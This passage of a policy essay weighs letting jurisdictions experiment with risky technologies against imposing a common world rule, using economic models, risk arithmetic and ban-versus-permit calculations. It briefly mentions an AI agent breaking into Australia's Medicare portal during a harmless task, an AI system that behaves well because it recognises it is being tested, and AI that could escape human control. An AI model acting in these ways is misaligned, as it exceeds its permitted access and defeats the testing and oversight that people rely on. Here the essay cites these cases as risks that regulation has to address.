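Having many jurisdictions provides variety only if they choose differently. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that they often don't. He had wondered how American regulation could have held back nuclear power and new kinds of aircraft when dozens of other countries were free to go ahead. He argues that influential people everywhere talk to each other and reach a consensus, which regulators follow because they will be blamed more for a failure if they have deviated from it. He compares this to a band of foragers who settle a dispute by gossiping until everyone agrees.

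Hanson's examples include radio spectrum, where most countries copied what he considers a bad American system, and human cloning, which many people had expected China to allow. In early 2020 most governments changed their approach to Covid within weeks of each other. He concludes that policy varies far more over time than from place to place, and that the world tries too few alternatives.

The pattern has important exceptions. France built enough reactors in the 1970s and 1980s to supply most of its electricity, and Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020. In 2021, British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with Covid, an approach that Hanson had complained was rejected everywhere. One reader replied that regulators may agree because they have all learned the same best practice, especially in aviation, where investigators study every crash. Another noted that politicians punish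 a regulator whose laxity leads to a catastrophe, and asked what pressure stops a regulator from being too strict.

If Hanson is right, a formal world rule would destroy less variety than it seems to, because much of that variety is already gone. But a government can abandon an informal consensus as soon as it dares to, while a treaty may require it to wait for the others.

AI rules still differ between jurisdictions, and some people think the world gains from this. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes a hopeful version of the Brussels effect, in which American companies experiment freely at home and later bring back the safety improvements they make for Europe. The article concedes that the companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up.

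### How much do policy laboratories teach?

Brandeis assumed that other states would learn from one state's experiment. States do copy one another, sometimes without much thought. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) reports that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typing errors. But a state that can copy its neighbour's success has reason to wait and let the neighbour take the risk.

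Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that this affects which experiments governments choose as well as how many they carry out. In their model, two districts each pick a policy somewhere on a line, such as how far a health reform should rely on markets. Each then decides whether to pay *k* to develop its policy, which succeeds with probability *p*. After seeing both results, each district keeps its own policy or copies the other's. With a simple measure of distance, a district that experimented ends up with

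*s − (y − t)² − k*,

where *y* is the policy it finally adopts, *t* is the policy it would ideally like, and *s* is 1 if the adopted policy succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Suppose *p* is one third and *k* is 0.25, as in an example from Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper, and the districts' ideal policies are 0.3 apart. Together, the districts would do best if each moved its experiment about 0.07 towards the other's ideal, so that a success would be easier to copy. Each could then expect a payoff of 0.29. Instead, each moves about 0.27 in the opposite direction, making its policy so unattractive that its neighbour has to experiment for itself. This reduces each district's expected payoff to 0.18.

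Now suppose a central government waits for the results and then imposes one of the two policies on both districts, choosing a success over a failure. Each district wants its own policy chosen and doesn't want the other's failure imposed on it. This gives each a stronger reason to experiment, so they don't need to move as far apart. Each now moves about 0.13 away and can expect 0.21. If the ideal policies were 0.4 apart, harmonising would leave both slightly worse off, because one district would have to accept a policy it disliked more.

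This argument applies only to harmonising after the experiments. A government that imposed a uniform policy at the start would have no results to choose from. Leaving districts free is also always better when there are at least 1/*p* of them, where *p* is each experiment's chance of success. For 195 countries, harmonising could help only if that chance were below about 0.5 per cent. Callander and Harstad also find that districts can reach the best outcome without harmonising if they pay one another the right amount for copying a successful policy.

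Strumpf compares local governments with a central one that must use the same policy everywhere. The central government considers what every region learns from an experiment, so it experiments more than local governments do when the regions are similar enough for one policy to suit them all. Having more regions also favours central experimentation, because each local government can then learn from more neighbours without taking any risk itself.

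In practice, central governments can try a policy in one place. British ministers ran well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years, and even Soviet leaders tested farm reforms in Georgia before extending them. Cai and Treisman therefore let the centre choose a separate policy for each district in their model in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007 working paper, final version 2009). They concluded that local governments usually experiment too little and central ones too much.

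They expect too much central experimentation because national politicians need to win only some of the districts. Suppose an experiment in one of three districts would leave that district worse off by 0.4 on average, while its lessons would leave each of the other two better off by 0.12. Together, the three would be worse off by 0.16. A local government would refuse the experiment, but a national candidate who promised to run it in one district would please voters in the other two, and could beat a rival who promised no experiments.

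The three models don't fully agree, mostly because they give the centre different powers.

| Model | What the centre can do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Strumpf | Set one policy for everyone | It experiments more than local governments if regions are similar |
| Cai and Treisman | Set a different policy in each district | It nearly always experiments at least as much as local governments |
| Callander and Harstad | Choose one policy for everyone after local experiments | It can raise welfare if districts are few and similar and success is unlikely |

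Strumpf also disagrees with Cai and Treisman about variety. In Strumpf's model, having several experiments to choose from can favour local governments, because each learns more by trying something its neighbour isn't trying. Cai and Treisman expect local governments to duplicate one another's work while the central government tries different experiments. Strumpf assumes that all the experiments look equally promising beforehand, whereas in this part of Cai and Treisman's model one looks better than the rest, so every district picks it.

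Having more jurisdictions strengthens the case for central control in two of the models and for local freedom in the third. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Strumpf's model and Cai and Treisman's compare the number of experiments, while Callander and Harstad's compares how well off people end up.

Most of this theory also assumes that a failed experiment hurts only the place that tried it. Cai and Treisman briefly drop that assumption. When an experiment harms the neighbours, a local government goes ahead however large the harm, while a central government cuts back because it needs the neighbours' votes. They find that without such spillovers, a central government may approve risky experiments, such as a new kind of nuclear plant, that no local politician would dare to try. Its temptation to do so should be weaker when the hazard is shared, since politicians can't confine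 a pandemic to a district whose votes they don't need.

A common authority can allow experiments as well as forbid them. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture responded to the dust storms of the 1930s by setting up research stations around the country to test soil conservation methods, which varied by region. They argue that such programmes are often more rigorous than a haphazard collection of state laws, because somebody plans the comparison and measures the results. But no world body has the department's money, staff or authority. A treaty is likely to work more like Strumpf's uniform policy unless governments draft it to allow experiments.

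### Six clean years

Even a well-planned comparison needs something to measure. When Oklahoma licensed ice makers, observers could have told from prices within a few years whether the policy was working. A safety policy for a rare disaster may go decades without a visible failure, whether it is good or bad.

Suppose 50 jurisdictions permit the same dangerous work and six years pass without a disaster, giving 300 jurisdiction-years of safe experience. If each has the same yearly risk *r*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *r* is just under 1 per cent, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk in each jurisdiction is below about 1 per cent. But if the risk in each were about 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster somewhere in a given year would still be about 39 per cent.

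Adding more jurisdictions doesn't tell us more about the combined risk. With 100 of them, six clean years would show that the yearly risk in each was below about 0.5 per cent, but there would be twice as many places for a disaster to start, so the upper limit on the combined yearly risk would still be 39 per cent. When a disaster anywhere strikes everyone, six clean years give only six observations of the world, however many jurisdictions there are. To be 95 per cent confident that the world's yearly risk was below 1 per cent, we would need about 300 clean years with the risk unchanged, which we won't get because the technology changes every year.

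Governments can also learn little from the record about whose rules are better. Suppose 25 of the jurisdictions have lax rules and a yearly risk of disaster of 0.1 per cent each, while the other 25 have strict rules and a tenth of that risk. The chance that neither group has a disaster in six years is about 85 per cent. By then the lax jurisdictions will probably have earned more from the work, so a strict government that judged by results would copy them.

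Defenders of experiments can reply that people learn from much more than disasters. Airliners rarely crash, but pilots report near misses and mechanics find cracks, so investigators can correct many faults before anyone dies. Laboratories have small failures too. The SARS infections in Beijing laboratories in 2004 spread to a nurse and to a researcher's mother, who died, before officials contained them. This showed how a virus could get out and pass through two further groups of people. The AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did little direct damage, but the break-in showed that an experimental model could attack real systems during a harmless task.

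Records of small failures can greatly improve the estimate. If the 300 jurisdiction-years included 12 laboratory infections, each jurisdiction would have about a 4 per cent chance of an infection a year. If one infection in 1,000 started a pandemic, the combined risk of a pandemic from all 50 jurisdictions would be about 0.2 per cent a year, far below 39 per cent. If one in 50 did, it would be about 4 per cent. Twelve contained infections can't show how often an infection would start a pandemic, so researchers would have to estimate that from other evidence, such as how easily the virus spreads and how quickly doctors recognise it.

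Other jurisdictions can learn from a near miss only if somebody reports it. Cai and Treisman point out that a local government may hide the details of a successful policy, because its voters compare it with its neighbours. A government whose laboratory attracts foreign companies has even more reason to hide a leak there. A common rule on reporting could therefore make separate experiments more useful. It would not help with a danger that gives no warning, such as an AI system that behaves well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested.

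### A ban that can end and a disaster that can't

If experience can't show how dangerous a technology is, governments have to decide whether they would rather risk banning a safe one and losing its benefits until they lift the ban, or permitting one that causes a catastrophe.

Let *π* be the chance that permission would lead to a disaster costing *D*. If the technology is safe, it is worth *B* a year, and a ban would last *T* years before research showed that it was safe. The ban is better if

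*πD > (1 − π)BT*.

Suppose *B* is 1, *T* is 10 years, *D* is 1,000 and *π* is 5 per cent. The ban prevents an expected loss of 50 and forgoes expected benefits of 9.5. With these values of *B*, *T* and *D*, the ban is worth having whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1 per cent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general version of this argument in 1974, when they considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The wilderness can't be restored once the land is developed, so waiting, which leaves the choice open, has an extra value if more information is on the way.

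The result depends heavily on the figures, and each change in the table is enough to reverse it.

| Assumption | Expected loss the ban prevents | Expected benefit it forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 9.5 |
| The chance of disaster is only 0.5 per cent | 5 | 9.95 |
| The ban lasts 100 years | 50 | 95 |
| The ban stops only 15 per cent of the risk | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| The ban also blocks protection worth 5 a year | 50 | 57 |

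A ban that never ends is a realistic worry. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of noise, and the ban was still in force half a century later. Regulators get little credit for lifting a ban, since the people who would benefit often don't know what they are missing. An international ban could be harder to lift, because any government that favors it can delay the change. With the original figures, a mistaken ban would become the worse error after about 53 years.

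Some bans do end. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later after writing a new review process. Governments could make bans easier to end by giving each one an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless they renewed it. But a single obstructive government might then block the renewal of a good rule.

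A ban might stop only 15 per cent of the risk if it drives work into secret laboratories or countries outside the agreement. The calculation then depends on enforcement, as Thierer argues. If a ban mostly hides the work, it may even increase the danger by making accidents harder to notice.

The most serious objection is that a ban can block protective research, which removes the difference between the two errors. Suppose research on a dangerous virus would lead to a vaccine that reduced the annual chance of a natural pandemic, also costing 1,000, by half a percentage point. The vaccine would be worth 5 a year. A ten-year ban would delay it, and lifting the ban later would not help people who had died in the meantime. The same could be true of AI systems that find software flaws before criminals do. A ban should therefore allow supervised protective research if researchers can show that safer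 methods won't work.

The calculation also assumes that waiting produces information. If governments ban an activity and nobody studies it safely during the ban, they will know no more after ten years than they did at the start. If they then lift the ban, it will only have postponed the disaster.

Most regulation doesn't involve such an unequal choice. If a city allows driverless taxis and they block ambulances, the city can take them off the road the next day. Some people may already have suffered, but other cities can learn from the mistake. In such cases, the arguments for erring on the side of a ban and for a world rule are both weak.

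### What a narrow rule leaves open

Jurisdictions therefore lose least from a common rule when it sets a minimum standard rather than harmonising all their rules, and covers only the few activities whose failure would be irreversible everywhere. The blogger unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of a body with a limited job. The agency's main task is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and France, Germany and Austria have made very different choices about nuclear power while all accepting its inspections.

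A rule against publishing methods for making pandemic viruses would leave countries free to compete over how they approve medicines, pay for hospitals or encourage vaccination. A rule for AI systems that could escape human control would not cover copyright, privacy, chatbots for children or driverless taxis. People who disliked their government's choices on these matters could still move, and other governments could copy whatever worked.

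Countries could also try different ways of meeting the minimum. If the rule limited the chance of a virus escaping, one country might require researchers to use harmless relatives of the virus, while another allowed the virus itself only in remote laboratories with long quarantines for staff. A third might ban the work. Inspectors could compare the countries' near misses without waiting for an outbreak. A rule that prescribed one type of laboratory would prevent that comparison, and if the design had a hidden flaw, every laboratory would share it.

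The list of forbidden activities would have to be precise. Thierer complains that people call even social media an existential threat, and a treaty against "dangerous AI" could cover almost anything a government disliked. Negotiators could instead name particular acts, such as releasing a model that has helped novices make a harmless substitute for a pandemic virus in supervised tests. A country that wanted to add recommendation algorithms to the list would then have to persuade the others that one country's mistake with these algorithms could irreversibly harm all the rest.
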